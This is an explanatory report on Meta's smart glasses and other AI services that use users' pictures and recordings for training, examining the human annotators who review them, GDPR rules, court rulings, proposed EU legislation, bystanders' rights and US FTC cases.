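Meta and the workers agree that human review takes place, so that is beyond serious doubt. Meta's reply also indirectly supports the workers' account of the filter, since the company would have little reason to blur faces if the pictures never showed anyone. The journalists could not count how often the filter fails because they did not gain access to the footage or to the rooms where the annotators worked. Annotators are also likely to remember and report the most disturbing images and forget the thousands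 of street signs and restaurant menus.

Less than two months after the investigation appeared, Meta ended its contract with Sama, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people* reports that the decision affected 1,108 workers, who received six days' notice. The cancellation may discourage annotators elsewhere from speaking to journalists, although its timing does not prove that Meta was punishing the workers for talking. Outsiders have few other sources on what happens after an upload. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office called the claims "concerning" and said it would write to Meta for information. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a lawsuit filed in California in March had grown in August to include people who had never worn the glasses but had been recorded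 by them.

The practice continued under new contractors, who were still labelling pictures from the glasses in August. Wearers could not refuse until Meta introduced its new setting in September, seven months after the Swedish investigation.

### From a reviewer's screen to a training run

The annotators' testimony is stronger evidence of training than anything in a privacy notice. Drawing boxes around objects is the normal way to prepare examples for a vision model, and it would be a laborious way to check a single answer. A company that pays for such labels almost certainly intends to train on some of them.

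After an annotator has seen a picture, the company may still reject it or set it aside to test a model, comparing the model's answers with the correct labels without adjusting any weights. A rating of an answer can likewise be used for training or only for a report on how well the assistant performs. Annotators work before these decisions are made and would not normally learn what happened to a clip. An outsider would need the developer's records of which files went into which model to trace a picture.

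Leaked documents can show why a company has people review users' data. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an article for 404 Media, drew on internal documents and real user prompts to report that people read ChatGPT conversations, some with sensitive personal details, to improve OpenAI's models. Because Cox saw both the users' words and the stated purpose, this evidence is firmer than recollection alone. However, it concerns typed prompts and does not establish that OpenAI handles pictures or voice recordings in the same way.

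Neither investigation provides enough information to estimate how likely a reviewer is to see a given user's data. Knowing the number of annotators is not enough, because nobody outside the companies knows how many items each annotator handles or how many items users send. The companies could publish the likelihood of review without exposing anyone's data.

### Voice assistants in 2019 and robot vacuums in 2022

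In 2019 Bloomberg reported that people employed to review recordings from Amazon's Echo speakers had heard intimate bedside conversations, and *The Guardian* reported the same of Apple's Siri. Apple responded that reviewers heard less than 1 per cent of daily Siri activations. Google, after a similar disclosure about its own assistant, said its experts reviewed about 0.2 per cent of audio clips. Outsiders could not check either figure, and a small share of a very large number of recordings is still a lot. But the figures gave users some idea of how likely their recordings were to be reviewed, and Meta's notices for its smart glasses contain nothing comparable.

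The companies also changed their rules. Apple made review opt-in, while Amazon kept it on by default and added a setting to refuse it, so reviewers could still access the recordings of anyone who did nothing. Meta's choice in 2026 for pictures from its glasses resembles Amazon's.

In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* published pictures that had leaked from test versions of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner made by iRobot. One showed a woman on the toilet. Workers in Venezuela hired to label the pictures had shared them in online groups. Because the journalists had the images, their report did not rely on workers' memories of what they had seen. Sama's ban on personal devices in its offices, which the Nairobi annotators described, is meant to prevent this kind of leak.

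The Roomba pictures came from opt-in collection, not training by default. According to iRobot, the robots were development models that it had never sold, placed in the homes of employees and paid testers who had agreed in writing to send data. Opt-in collection determined whose homes the robots recorded, but it did not protect those people once a labeller decided to share a picture. iRobot said it would stop working with the company that had supplied the labellers.

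## How EU regulators and courts judge training on users' data

The Hamburg authority's view is that Meta generally has no legal basis for training on bystanders' faces and voices, but in May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, including photos, videos and audio. Both applied the GDPR, under which the lawfulness of training depends on which data a company uses, whose they are and what those people could expect. A company could therefore be allowed to train on a publicly posted holiday photo but have no right to train on a picture taken in someone's kitchen.

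### Personal data and the choice of legal basis

The GDPR covers a photo or recording if anyone can identify the people in it by means reasonably likely to be used, so few pictures taken at home would fall outside it.

According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the GDPR does not rank the two main legal bases for training, consent and legitimate interests, so a company does not have to try consent first. The Irish regulator requested the opinion because national authorities had no common position on AI training.

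A company that relies on legitimate interests first judges for itself whether the training is fair. It has to document its reasoning and defend it if a regulator or court asks.

### Interest, necessity and balance

To rely on legitimate interests, a company must have an interest that is lawful, precisely described and real rather than speculative. This requirement is seldom hard to meet, and the EDPB gives developing a conversational assistant as an example of an interest that may qualify.

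The training must also be necessary for that interest, which means that it must help and that no less intrusive method would work as well. The EDPB says that using personal data is unnecessary if a company could achieve its aim with a model that involves none, and it tells regulators to look closely at how much personal data a company uses. The argument for relying on volunteers therefore has legal weight if their recordings would train a model equally well.

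The last step is to weigh the company's interest against the rights of the people in the data. The EDPB treats financial and location data as potentially serious, and it considers how many people the training affects and whether they are children. Much depends on what people could reasonably expect when they handed over the data, which a line in a privacy policy is not enough to establish. Regulators should also consider whether the data were public, whether people gave the data directly to the company and what privacy settings the service offered. In a 2023 case about Meta's advertising, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' rights, given how extensive the processing was and that users could not expect it, particularly if the user was a child.

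A company that would fail the balancing test can add safeguards, but these count only if they go beyond its existing legal duties. The EDPB suggests replacing names with fake ones, letting people report that a model has reproduced their data, and leaving enough time between collecting data and training on them for people to exercise their rights.

Another suggested safeguard is an unconditional opt-out before training starts, which goes further than the ordinary right to object. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a person has to object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it shows compelling reasons that override the person's interests. With an unconditional opt-out, users don't have to give reasons. Companies that offer one are partly complying with the law and partly strengthening their case for when their interests are weighed against those of users.

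### New purposes and sensitive data

A company that collects a picture for one purpose and later decides to train on it must check that the new purpose is compatible with the old one, considering the link between them, the context, the sensitivity of the data, the likely consequences and any safeguards. The Cologne court held that even if the purposes are compatible, the company still needs a legal basis for the training. This matters for inherited settings, where people made the earlier choice in order to keep a history.

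Article 9 sets a stricter rule for data about health, religion, sexual orientation and some other subjects, and for biometric data used to identify people. It prohibits processing this data unless a specific exception applies, for example because the person gave explicit consent or plainly made the information public. Legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions, so a company that trains on such data needs both an ordinary legal basis and an exception. According to Europrivacy, the EDPB repeated this point in its guidelines on collecting web data for AI.

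The CJEU reads this prohibition broadly. Information counts as health data if someone could deduce a person's health from it, whether or not the company intends to do so. If a company collects a mixed dataset without separating out the sensitive items, a single sensitive item can bring the entire dataset under the prohibition.

### The test applied to a family photo

Suppose Mara uploads a photo of her son's birthday party and asks an assistant to write an invitation for next year's. The photo shows her son and two of his friends, one of whom is holding an asthma inhaler. Mara has never changed the training setting.

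The photo is personal data about three children because it shows their faces. Mara never agreed to training, so the company has to rely on legitimate interests. Building a better assistant probably counts as one.

Necessity is harder to show. A model may need many pictures of parties, but the company would have to explain why it cannot blur these children's faces or use photos from families who volunteered.

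The balance also looks worse for the company than it did in the Cologne case. The photo was never public, its subjects are children, and a parent who asks for an invitation may not expect the photo to be used for training. A prominent notice and an easy opt-out would improve the company's position towards Mara, but not towards the two friends, whose parents may not know that the photo exists. A regulator might still accept the training if the company had reliably removed the faces first.

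The inhaler raises a separate problem because it suggests that an identifiable boy has asthma. Mara cannot waive his protection, and no exception obviously applies unless his parents explicitly consent. A strict reading of Article 9 would keep this photo out of training regardless of how the interests balance. A company that trains on millions of uploads would have to find every such detail beforehand, which nobody can do reliably. The Cologne court and the EU's governments have both looked for ways to avoid this result.

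### When a trained model still contains personal data

According to the EDPB, the GDPR can still apply to a model after training, even though the model consists of numbers, because personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights. Researchers have sometimes managed to extract such data. For a model to count as anonymous, there must be an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the personal data of any person in the training data directly from the model, or obtain them through queries, deliberately or by accident.

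Regulators decide case by case whether a trained model counts as anonymous. They look at whether the developer limited the personal data it used, whether it applied techniques such as differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much one record can change a model), and how it tested the result. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried. A model open to the public may need tougher testing than one that only employees can use. Some models can never count as anonymous, and the European Data Protection Board gives the example of a model fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice.

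If the training was unlawful, a regulator can fine the developer, restrict the processing or order the developer to delete the unlawfully used data. If that is impossible, the regulator can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or even the model. The order must be proportionate, so the developer may be able to retrain the model instead of deleting it.

The effect of unlawful training on a model's later use depends on whether personal data remain in the model. If they do, the original violation may make it unlawful for the developer to run the model. Another company that deploys it has to make appropriate checks on where it came from, and would struggle to claim it did not know about a violation that a regulator or court had already found. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to its operation, so the earlier violation does not affect it. This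 could reward a developer that trains unlawfully and then anonymises the model, because regulators can still punish the training but the developer may keep the product.

### What "disconnected from your account" means in law

Google says it disconnects search media from users' accounts before training on them. The CJEU's judgment of 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* helps determine when such a step takes data outside the GDPR.

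The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerns comments collected by the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that handles failing banks. The SRB gathered them from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español while deciding whether to compensate them after the bank's resolution in 2017. It replaced the names with random codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could link the codes back to people, according to datenschutz-notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the people who commented about Deloitte. A lower court partly annulled that decision.

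The CJEU set aside the lower court's judgment and held that a person's opinions necessarily relate to that person, and that coded data are not always personal data for a recipient, as Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) explains. The duty to inform people, however, depends on the collecting organisation's position when it collects the data. The case arose under the separate data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data identically, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

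Under earlier, stricter EDPB guidelines, as Europrivacy summarises them, data stay personal if the company or anyone else can link them back to someone. After the judgment, the same file can be personal data for one organisation and not for another.

This gives a company in Google's position only limited help. If the company keeps a key that links a picture to an account, the picture remains personal data in its hands. If it destroys the link, the picture is still personal data when its content identifies someone, as Mara's photo of the medicine bottle does by showing her name on the pharmacy label. A contractor who receives pictures under code numbers has a better argument that they are not personal data, but that argument is weak if the pictures show names or recognisable faces. The company must tell users who will receive their data, even if the recipient cannot identify them.

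### The Irish regulator, Meta and X

Meta and X have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) takes the lead in supervising them. In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it wanted to train its language model on data from adult users in Europe, and in June it told users that training would start on 26 June. The DPC and consumer groups raised concerns, and the Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, arguing that Meta should ask for consent. Meta postponed the plan.

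The DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order against X that August. X had been training Grok on Europeans' public posts since 7 May but had offered an opt-out only from mid-July, and not to everyone at once. X called the DPC's request overbroad and said the regulator was singling it out, but agreed to stop using posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. It made this commitment permanent on 4 September, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the training had been lawful.

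On the same day, the DPC asked the EDPB for what became Opinion 28/2024. In April 2025, the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's training on public posts.

Meta returned to the DPC with a revised plan after the EDPB published its opinion. The DPC consulted its counterparts and made recommendations, and Meta's safeguards came to include a right to object and the removal of some identifiers. Freshfields (2025), a law firm, describes this process as close cooperation. The DPC did not prohibit the training but told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked, so it let the training begin before it had that evidence.

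In May 2025 noyb sent Meta a formal demand to stop training AI on its users' data. It argued that Meta could ask for consent, since it would have enough data even if only a minority of its European users agreed. Meta maintained that no less intrusive method would work as well and that it needed posts from across Europe to adapt its AI to regional customs.

### The Cologne ruling

On 12 May 2025, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Cologne court for an injunction against Meta, which planned to start training AI on users' data on 27 May. Because this was an urgent procedure, the judges made only a summary assessment, and Meta had to show that its factual claims were more likely true than not.

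The association challenged only Meta's use of public content, not its use of conversations with Meta AI. It proposed that Meta train on those conversations alone as a milder alternative. The ruling therefore did not decide whether Meta may train on a photo that someone sends to its assistant.

On necessity, the association suggested anonymous or synthetic data and argued that Meta had to justify each item it used. The court replied that the law cannot require the impossible. It saw no sufficiently reliable alternative and had no doubt that Meta needed large amounts of data.

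The court devoted more of its judgment to the balancing test. It thought that training would rarely cause new social or professional harm, because the posts were already public and search engines could find them. It acknowledged that a model might memorize personal data and that removing the data later would be difficult. It counted in Meta's favour that identifiers were removed and that users could keep their posts out of training by making them private or objecting. It found the objection form easy to use and about six weeks' notice sufficient.

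The court rejected part of Meta's case, finding that users could expect AI training only on what they had posted since 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement. It still allowed training on older posts, because users could object and because EU lawmakers had said they wanted Europe to lead in trustworthy AI. The Hamburg commissioner, whom the court heard, broadly agreed that users could expect training on new posts, including pictures, but put the date from which they could expect it nearly a year later.

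The court conceded that people who appear in someone else's posts have no effective way to object, but it considered the intrusion slight enough to accept.

The court's treatment of sensitive data is more contestable. It agreed that the training set would contain such data and that people had not made public what others posted about them. But it relied on a CJEU case about search engines, where the ban on processing such data applies to the operator only after someone asks it to remove a result. By analogy, the court held that if a developer isn't targeting sensitive data, the ban takes effect when the affected person asks for removal. Removal is harder for a developer, though, because it cannot take a photo's influence out of a trained model as easily as a search engine can drop a link. The judges recognised this difficulty and noted that the question might have to go to the CJEU in full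 proceedings.

The urgent ruling is final (Loschelder, 2025), and Freshfields finds it convincing. The Hamburg authority had begun its own urgent proceedings to halt training on Germans' data for at least three months, according to Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025), but Meta started training on schedule.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws, with claimed savings of €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

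The Commission's proposed Article 88c of the GDPR would recognise developing and operating AI as a possible legitimate interest. Companies would still have to show that the processing is necessary and pass the balancing test, and people would have an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. The Commission also proposed an exception for sensitive data that a developer cannot feasibly remove. Its proposed narrower definition of personal data would have put some coded data outside the GDPR.

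National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, at first rejected Article 88c in a draft of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Accounts of the next draft, dated 21 May, conflict. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that the draft deleted the legitimate interests provision, whereas *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026) reported new language suggesting that AI could rely on that basis. The draft may have dropped the article and put a softer statement elsewhere. That would fit Denmark's complaint, in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), that little simplification was left after the removal of Article 88c.

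The provision returned under Ireland's presidency as Article 88bis, and governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the article would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI based on legitimate interests, without asking for consent. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data but wants new rules on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes, to make AI training easier.

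The Council also replaced the proposed unconditional right to object with a reference to Article 21, according to *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026). Article 21 is the present law, so people would keep their current right to object but lose the stronger one that the Commission had offered in return for firmer permission to train.

Under an earlier Council draft, the exception for sensitive data would not have covered material collected through prompts, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. A developer could not then have used the exception for the inhaler in Mara's uploaded picture.

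Rudl writes that Germany joined Austria and Estonia in voting against the position in the October vote, while noyb says the text passed with German support. The German objections Rudl describes concern cookie rules and a missing impact assessment, so Germany may have supported the AI clause while opposing the package.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament's political camps were still far apart in October 2026, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). In early December, Parliament had no position and expected to adopt one in February 2027. Parliament, the Council and the Commission then have to negotiate a common text.

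### The dispute over Article 88bis

Supporters of the clause mainly want legal certainty. The industry group EAIF (2026) says that doubts about the legal basis have contributed to European companies' decisions to train models outside the EU, which doesn't benefit the people whose data they use. The law and economics think tank ICLE argues that the EDPB accepted legitimate interests in terms so open that regulators can still decide almost any case either way. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, Europe's data protection authorities consider the clause unnecessary because Opinion 28/2024 already allows companies to rely on legitimate interests. If lawmakers adopt the clause, the authorities want them to spell out how companies must carry out the assessment and handle objections.

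The regulators are right that the legal basis already exists, but as ICLE argues, a developer cannot know in advance whether its own processing will pass the balancing test. A general clause would not remove that uncertainty as long as the test stays. It would mostly confirm that AI development can be a legitimate interest, which is the point companies already win most easily.

Opponents think the clause would do far more. noyb argued in *AI* (2026) that processing "in the context of AI" would become lawful automatically, even for data that people entered decades ago and for people who were never customers. Schrems called this "digital expropriation". In ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), teachers' unions objected to companies training on pupils' and teachers' data and urged governments to reject the article. Latvia's concern, in comments to the Council of the EU, was that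 special rules for one technology undermine a law meant to treat all technologies alike.

noyb's "automatically" probably overstates the effect. Cornelißen and Rudl both describe a clause that relies on the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interests, and that provision contains the necessity and balancing conditions. A court could still find that parents did not expect a company to train on their children's party photos. The fear has some basis, though. The Cologne judges gave Meta's interest extra weight because of general statements in EU law about leadership in AI, and an article written specifically for AI training would give the next court a stronger reason to do so.

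The criticism that the Council's text drops the unconditional right to object is better founded. ICLE had defended the Commission's clause partly because it included that right. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at noyb, told Soares that under the Council's text users would have to justify their objections while companies could carry on training. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) quotes Ireland's trade minister, Helen McEntee, as saying that the agreement maintains "high standards for data privacy". Many assistants already let users turn training off without giving a reason. The Commission's text would have required companies to honour that refusal, but the Council's would let them override it in some circumstances.

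## How EU law treats people recorded by someone else's device

A right to object, conditional or not, helps only people who know that a company has their data. Suppose Mara wears Ray-Ban Meta glasses on a tram in Hamburg and asks the assistant to translate a poster. The glasses photograph the poster along with Jonas, a stranger sitting under it. Mara has accepted Meta's terms and can change her settings, but Jonas has no account and may not realise that the glasses contain a camera. Meta could train on his face unless Mara turns off picture storage, and he has no say in her choice and can't find out what it was.

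Mara cannot consent on his behalf either. Under the GDPR, consent has to come from the person the data are about, so whatever she accepted when she set up the glasses covers at most her own data.

Jonas formally has the same rights as a customer to ask Meta for a copy of his data, object to its use or demand its deletion. But Kleanthi Sardeli of noyb told Soares that a bystander would first have to learn of the recording and then ask the wearer in person to delete it. Even that might not work on the tram, because pictures the assistant takes to answer a question never appear in the wearer's gallery. Mara would have to find the interaction in her account and delete it there.

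If Jonas wrote to Meta, the company would have to find him among pictures linked to Mara's account rather than his name. Searching by face would mean making faceprints of everyone in the collection, which would be more intrusive than the original photo. Article 11 of the GDPR does not oblige a company to gather extra data just to identify the person making a request. Jonas could help by supplying the time and the tram line, if he knew them.

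### Where the household exemption ends

The GDPR does not apply to people's purely personal or household activities. Without this household exemption, anyone who kept a holiday album would need a legal basis for including photos of other people. According to the EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted on 13 October, the exemption covers a wearer who shares a photo only with a relative or friend, or who uses the glasses for personal translation in a private context.

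The GDPR's exemption for personal or household activities does not cover a wearer who posts a photo taken with smart glasses on a public social media account or uses the glasses for professional or political purposes. That wearer becomes a controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and has all of a controller's duties, including telling people about the recording. Criminal law may apply even to private use.

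Mara's tram ride falls between these examples, since the translation is for personal use but the tram is not a private place. The EDPB wants the exemption read narrowly and case by case, and cites the CJEU's 2014 judgment in *Ryneš*. In that case, the court held that the exemption did not cover a homeowner's security camera that also filmed the public street. A court might treat Mara more leniently, because she took one picture of a poster, while a fixed camera films everyone who passes.

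The Hamburg authority is stricter. According to *Smart Glasses and the GDPR* (Krempl, 2026), it holds that wearers lose the exemption if they film uninvolved people or allow Meta to train its AI. They then need their own legal basis, which they will seldom have. Reuter quotes the authority as concluding that recording people outside the wearer's close friends and family is unlawful except in rare cases of legitimate interest. Wearers cannot rely on consent, because people cannot give informed consent to a recording they don't notice. The authority does not accept the recording light as sufficient notice and expects wearers to add a pictogram or speak to the people around them.

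Under the condition about training, a setting that Meta switched on could make Mara legally responsible for strangers' data, if "allowing" training includes doing nothing. This has some logic, because a recording that is also used to develop a company's products no longer serves only her private life. But it is harsh on someone who never opened the settings menu and gains nothing directly from the training. The authority seems to trace the problem to Meta, since Krempl reports that it sees hardly any legal basis for everyday use in public until Meta improves the design and the default settings.

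*Meta could face Dutch ban on camera glasses over secret filming* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority (AP) warned in September 2026 that wearers may not share images from the glasses unless everyone pictured has agreed. If the warning covers a photo sent to one friend, it goes further than the statement the EDPB adopted a month later.

### What the company owes to bystanders

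The household exemption can protect Mara but not Meta. The GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for someone's private activity, including the maker of the glasses and the provider of the AI. The EDPB gives an example almost identical to the tram case, in which a provider is a controller when it analyses an image from the glasses that includes other people to answer the wearer's question. Meta therefore has duties towards Jonas as soon as it processes the picture, whether or not it ever uses the picture for training.

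Two parties that jointly decide the purpose and means of processing are joint controllers. If Mara filmed the tram for a public channel, she would decide to publish the video, while Meta would decide how its AI analysed the footage. Whether they shared responsibility would depend on the facts of each step. Responsibility for training is simpler to assign, because Meta decides which files to use, for which model and for how long, and Mara can influence this only through the setting.

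The EDPB adds that makers and service providers cannot transfer their own obligations, such as informing bystanders, to wearers and should not rely on wearers to meet them. A line in the terms of use telling Mara to ask permission does not fulfil Meta's duty to Jonas.

*EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the board considers consent from non-users for AI training difficult to obtain and legitimate interests "particularly difficult to demonstrate".

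Meta would do badly on the balancing test here because Jonas has no relationship with the company, had no reason to expect the training and could not object in time. The Cologne court accepted that people shown in other users' posts could not effectively object, but those posts were already public, whereas nobody had published Jonas's picture.

The Hamburg authority took a firmer position a month earlier, finding that Meta generally has no legal basis for such training. Rijo reports that it rejected both consent and legitimate interests as legal bases. The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and a company that reliably removed every bystander before training would have a better case. However, the annotators in Nairobi described filters that fell well short of this.

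Neither document forces Meta to change anything. The EDPB's statement is eight pages of what it calls preliminary reflections. It names no manufacturer and is not binding, and "difficult" does not mean impossible. But the national authorities that make up the board also enforce the GDPR, so Meta has a fair idea of how they would approach a complaint. The Hamburg report is one authority's legal assessment, and Meta's lead supervisor is the Irish DPC.

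### Whether people notice the recording light

For now, the recording light is the only notice the glasses give bystanders, and two German authorities disagree about how well it works. The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which can take disguised recording devices off the market, examined several Ray-Ban Meta models at different distances and in different light. According to *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026), it concluded that a bystander could clearly recognise a recording from up to five metres away. The agency did not let Correctiv see its records and has no plans to publish them.

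The Hamburg authority found that only people standing close to the wearer and looking almost straight at the glasses would regularly notice the light, as Nicolaus reports. The light was hardest to see outdoors in sunshine. Neither authority has published enough detail for anyone to repeat its test.

The agency and the Hamburg authority disagree partly because they apply different laws. The agency applies section 8 of Germany's telecommunications and digital services data protection act (TDDDG), which bans devices that look like everyday objects and are intended for secret recording. Selling one is a crime punishable by a fine or up to two years in prison, according to Notebookcheck. In 2017 the agency used the ban against Cayla, an internet-connected doll. The Hamburg authority was applying the GDPR, which requires that people be told who is processing their data and why. A light could be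 bright enough to keep the glasses from being banned and still give passers-by far less information than the GDPR requires. Thomas Fuchs, who heads the Hamburg authority, said he could follow the agency's decision in the abstract but could have imagined a different one.

The five-metre finding matters less for training than it seems, because Meta's contractors labelled pictures that the assistant took to answer questions, and on second-generation glasses the light stays off when it takes them. Jonas could look at Mara's glasses from a metre away and see no signal. Even if the light came on, he could not learn from it that a contractor might look at the picture or that Meta might train on it.

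People also have to know what the light means. In a survey by HateAid, a German organisation that campaigns against digital violence, 61 per cent of adults did not recognise it as a recording signal, and 65 per cent could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. Soares, who reports these figures, does not give the sample size or the wording of the questions, which could both affect how much weight the figures deserve. If the survey used a still photograph, the blinking light might have been harder to interpret. But people who know they are taking part in a survey about glasses look more carefully than passengers on a tram.

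HateAid is also a party to the dispute, since it wants Germany to stop sales of one model. But its result is compatible with the Network Agency's, because a person can see a light without knowing what it is for.

Industry figures also show strong demand for a clear recording signal. Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from Germany's digital industry association, cites a representative survey of people aged 16 and over. In it, 82 per cent considered a clearly visible recording signal important and 76 per cent did not want others to record them with smart glasses. Yet 43 per cent had used smart glasses or would like to, so many people seem willing to wear a device that they would not want others to record them with.

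Anu Talus, who chairs the EDPB, suggested brighter lights, sounds, notifications on nearby phones and distinctive designs. Meta made the recording light larger after the Irish DPC criticised the 2021 model. The company also forbids wearers to cover the light, and the device is built to stop recording if they do, but the Hamburg report found that people can get around this safeguard.

### Cases in the Netherlands and Germany

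A case in Amsterdam deals most directly with training. In late September 2026, lawyers for two Dutch foundations, Offlimits and The Firewall, demanded that Meta withdraw its AI glasses from sale. The foundations argued that the glasses breach criminal laws against photographing and filming people without their consent (Darroch, *Privacy campaigners to ask court to ban sale of Meta AI glasses*, 2026). The consumers' association Consumentenbond joined them, and on 13 October the three groups asked for a date for summary proceedings (Nieuws.nl, *Meta-bril voor de rechter*, 2026).

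The court heard the case on 26 November. The groups want a halt to sales, changes to glasses already in use, and an order barring Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares expects a ruling by 24 December.

Meta told the court that it did not design the glasses for secret filming and is not responsible for misuse. It also argued that a ban is a matter for politicians or the regulator. These are serious arguments against a sales ban, since a voyeur could use most devices with a camera. Neither rebuts the claim about training. When Mara asks about a poster, she is using the glasses as intended, and Meta decides what to do with the picture afterwards. The judges could therefore leave the glasses on sale and still restrict the training.

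After examining six models, the AP told consumers on 19 November not to buy AI camera glasses for general use for now, and it urged cafés and festivals to ban them in their house rules. It does not consider an outright ban the solution, and the Dutch cabinet said in September that it saw no reason for one. Some businesses have acted on their own initiative. Several music venues banned the glasses after a man filmed women near the toilets at a festival in Rotterdam, and the optician chain Hans Anders stopped selling them in October. House rules give bystanders some protection inside a venue, but they don't protect Jonas on the tram unless the transport company adopts a ban too. Hamburg's state parliament called for such a ban on public transport in September, along with one in swimming pools.

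In Germany, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) sued the company behind Ray-Ban on 24 November. It argues that the seller did not tell buyers that using the glasses in public can breach privacy law. The suit builds on the risk the Hamburg authority described, that people who buy and wear the glasses may be liable for recording strangers. The federation is also acting against Meta over its advertising. iBusiness' *Smart Glasses* (2026) reports that it has opened proceedings, while Bergt (2026), in *Smart Glasses*, describes the suit as planned. Better warnings would help buyers such as Mara more than bystanders, who never see the packaging or the online shop.

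On 12 August HateAid filed a criminal complaint with the cybercrime unit of the Frankfurt prosecutor's office against the management of Meta's Irish subsidiary, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers. HateAid (2026) argues that selling the glasses violates the TDDDG. To succeed, it would have to persuade prosecutors to reject the Network Agency's reading of the same law. The complaint concerns the sale of the device, so even a conviction would not decide whether Meta may train on the pictures it already holds.

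### What restrictions would mean for blind wearers

The glasses can read a letter or street sign aloud to a blind wearer, leaving both hands free. The EDPB lists help for people with disabilities among the benefits, including audio assistance and hazard warnings. Bitkom wants regulators to treat accessibility as a binding criterion when they assess such devices, and it prefers public information and better product design to bans. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, accepts the benefits for medicine and people with disabilities but says these benefits do not exempt the devices from EU law.

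A sales ban would take this help away, and so would a café's house rule when someone there needs the menu read out. A ban on training would leave it in place, because the assistant can read the menu and then discard the image. Bitkom itself distinguishes processing an image to perform a function from storing it. The GDPR applies in both cases, but the intrusion on a stranger is much smaller if the image is deleted within seconds.

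Meta could reply that the assistant will serve blind people better if it learns from the pictures they take, which are often blurred or badly framed. That is a good reason to collect such pictures from blind people who agree to provide them, but a weaker reason to keep the faces of everyone nearby.

Blind wearers would also find it hardest to warn people that they are being recorded, as the Hamburg authority expects wearers to do, because they cannot see who is in front of the camera. For them in particular, the signal has to come from the glasses.

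## Laws and cases outside the European Union

No general federal law in the United States requires a company to obtain consent, or to pass a test like the GDPR's balancing test, before it trains AI on customers' photos or recordings. A company may turn on this training by default unless a narrower law applies, such as one on children's data or faceprints. Where no such law applies, a company faces legal trouble mainly for misleading people about what it does.

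### The Federal Trade Commission and deleted models

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces it. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. If a company accurately describes its training default and provides a working off switch, the FTC would find it hard to show deception and would have to show harm to call the default unfair.

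Everalbum, a California company, ran a photo and video storage app called Ever. In February 2017 it added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them, and it turned face recognition on for all mobile app users. From May 2018 it let users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU choose whether to use face recognition. It probably gave users in the three states this choice because those states had biometric privacy laws. Everyone else had no way to turn face recognition off until April 2019, but the FTC alleged that from July 2018 Everalbum was telling users it would stay off unless they turned it on.

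Everalbum also extracted millions of faces from users' photos, combined them with public datasets and used them to develop face recognition, some of which went into services it sold to businesses. Under a settlement announced in January 2021, it had to delete the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts, the numerical descriptions it had made of faces without express consent, and any face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. Lawyers call the forced deletion of models algorithmic disgorgement. Deleting the whole model avoids the difficulty of removing one photo's influence from it.

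In 2023 the FTC brought a similar case against Ring, Amazon's maker of doorbells and home security cameras. Employees and contractors could open customers' private videos, and one employee watched thousands of recordings of women in bedrooms, bathrooms and other intimate spaces. Ring also used videos to train algorithms, relying on a line in its terms that claimed a right to use recordings for "product improvement and development". The FTC considered this inadequate notice. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million for customer refunds and to delete videos and face data it had obtained before 2018, along with any models and algorithms derived from the videos.

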